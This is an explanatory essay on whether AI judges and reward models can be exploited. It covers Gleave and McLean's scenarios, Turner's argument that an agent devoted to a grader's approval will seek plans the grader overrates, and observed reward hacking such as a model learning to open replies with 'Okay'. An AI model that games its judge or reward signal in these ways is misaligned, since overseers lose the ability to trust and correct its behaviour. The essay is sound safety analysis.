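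Gleave and McLean consider three futures, in which researchers solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, after it does, or never. If the solution comes only afterwards, the judges that help train the first such systems will still be exploitable. They also acknowledge that some errors are tolerable. If a flawed judge rewards a self-driving car for circling the block but penalizes every crash, the car will waste time without hurting anyone.

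Later evidence is mixed. Larger judges resisted one of Tiwari and colleagues' attacks, but an agent in training still exploited one of these judges. Zhang and colleagues' result is closer to what Gleave and McLean feared. In *Exploitable by Default*, a later interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said that developers might just about manage to make attacks on Go programs very hard, but that this offers little reassurance about general-purpose systems, which have access to more and more things. This evidence doesn't settle whether judges will remain exploitable, because it concerns only particular systems and attacks.

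A commenter on Gleave and McLean's essay objected that if people keep labelling the agent's current behaviour, the judge needs to be right only about that behaviour. Poor robustness would then just mean collecting more labels. Gleave partly agreed, but replied that if people have to correct most exploits one by one, they could need so many labels that they might as well reward the agent directly. He expected the problem to be worst when developers want an agent to do much better than people, because that takes long training and fresh human labels would cost too much.

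### Caring about the score or about the thing scored

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't try to build a judge that can withstand an agent devoted to its approval. He considers a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor's ultimate goal is a high rating. Such an actor has a reason to look for any plan that gets a high rating, including plans the grader overrates. If the range of plans is large, some overrated plans will score higher than every honest one. Turner thinks it very unlikely that anyone can train a grader without such errors, even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor. The actor will therefore try to fool the grader even if training gave it exactly the goal the designers intended.

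Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about the thing the grader was meant to measure. He compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with a child who wants to work hard. The first gains from anything that misleads his mother into thinking he is working hard. The second wants the work itself, so he walks away if his friends' talk about a video game is likely to distract him in class. He may still compare plans and pick the one that seems best, and he may pick a bad one by mistake. But he has no reason to look for plans that he would overrate, because carrying one out wouldn't get the work done.

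The argument applies to agents that search widely. Turner accepts that a grader can be safe if the agent has only a few actions to choose from, or if the designers have written down the exact plans they want. The text-game agents pick from a short list of commands, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to them. It would fully apply to an agent that writes long plans to please a morality classifier.

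Part of the danger comes from how many plans an agent compares, whatever its motive. An agent that cares about hard work could also settle on an overrated plan if it compared enough plans using its own flawed estimate. Turner answers that this agent, unlike one that wants only the rating, has a reason to search less widely or to distrust a plan that looks too good, because choosing an overrated plan would defeat its own purpose.

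Critics replied that a good grader could also read the reasoning behind a plan, reject any plan to search for the grader's weaknesses, and keep the actor from becoming more capable unless the grader improved too. These safeguards help only if the grader rates some honest plan above every plan that tricks it, and Turner doubts anyone can make a grader that robust.

Another reply is that developers often don't know exactly what they want. They can't instil a love of diamonds in an agent if they are still deciding between diamonds and sapphires, but a grader could give higher scores to plans that help them decide. Turner's alternative requires developers to choose the value in advance, which is a lot to ask when the value is morality.

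The most important reply here is that a judge's errors can shape an agent's values even if developers don't intend the agent to aim at the judge's approval. Suppose developers want an agent to value diamonds and reward it whenever a camera shows some. If the agent earns the reward by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, training may produce an agent that values pictures of diamonds.

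### Search by the agent and selection by training

A judge's errors can do harm through two different processes. An agent that plans for approval chooses the plan p with the highest

Ĵ(p)

where Ĵ is the agent's own prediction of the judge's score. Training instead adjusts the agent's internal weights θ to raise

E[J(a)], averaged over the acts a that the agent tries

where J is the judge's actual score. In planning, a prediction of the judge's score is part of the agent's reasoning. Training can favour an overrated act even if the agent has no idea that a judge exists, as in the example of the word "kindly".

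Turner's argument is about planning. He explicitly excludes using scores as training rewards, because a reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. Gleave and McLean are also concerned about training, and they point out that it will tend to exploit a helper even if the main system doesn't try to. The nearest unblocked strategy can arise in planning or training, since any search that passes over a forbidden act can find a similar one. Yudkowsky's smiley faces are mainly a problem of planning, because a machine would have to work out how to make them before it was ever rewarded for one.

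Nearly all the experiments described earlier provide evidence about which behaviors training selects. When a language model learned to begin its replies with "Okay", the higher scores the reward model gave such replies were enough to explain the habit. Nobody showed that the language model was thinking about the reward model. Such results therefore don't test Turner's claim about motives, and they don't support the hope that an agent with good motives could train safely against a bad judge.

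If Turner is right, the judge still has to be accurate about the acts that occur in training, but not about every plan the agent might think of afterwards. That would greatly reduce the number of cases the judge has to get right, provided the agent's training ends before people use it. But if the developers keep training it on the judge's scores, new errors in those scores can keep changing what the agent values.

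Gleave and McLean suggest that developers could reduce this damage by periodically returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the corrected judge. In the diamond example, they would correct the camera's error and return to a version of the agent that had never earned a reward for the picture. Gleave expects this to need far more data than ordinary training, though it could also expose exploits, because the retrained agent should behave differently if the old judge had been rewarding one.

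Researchers could also test which kind of agent they have trained. After training ends, they could tell the agent that a new judge, which makes different errors, will score its work. An agent that aims at approval should start to look for the new judge's errors. An agent that has only picked up habits should keep using the phrases the old judge scored highly, even if the new judge penalizes them.
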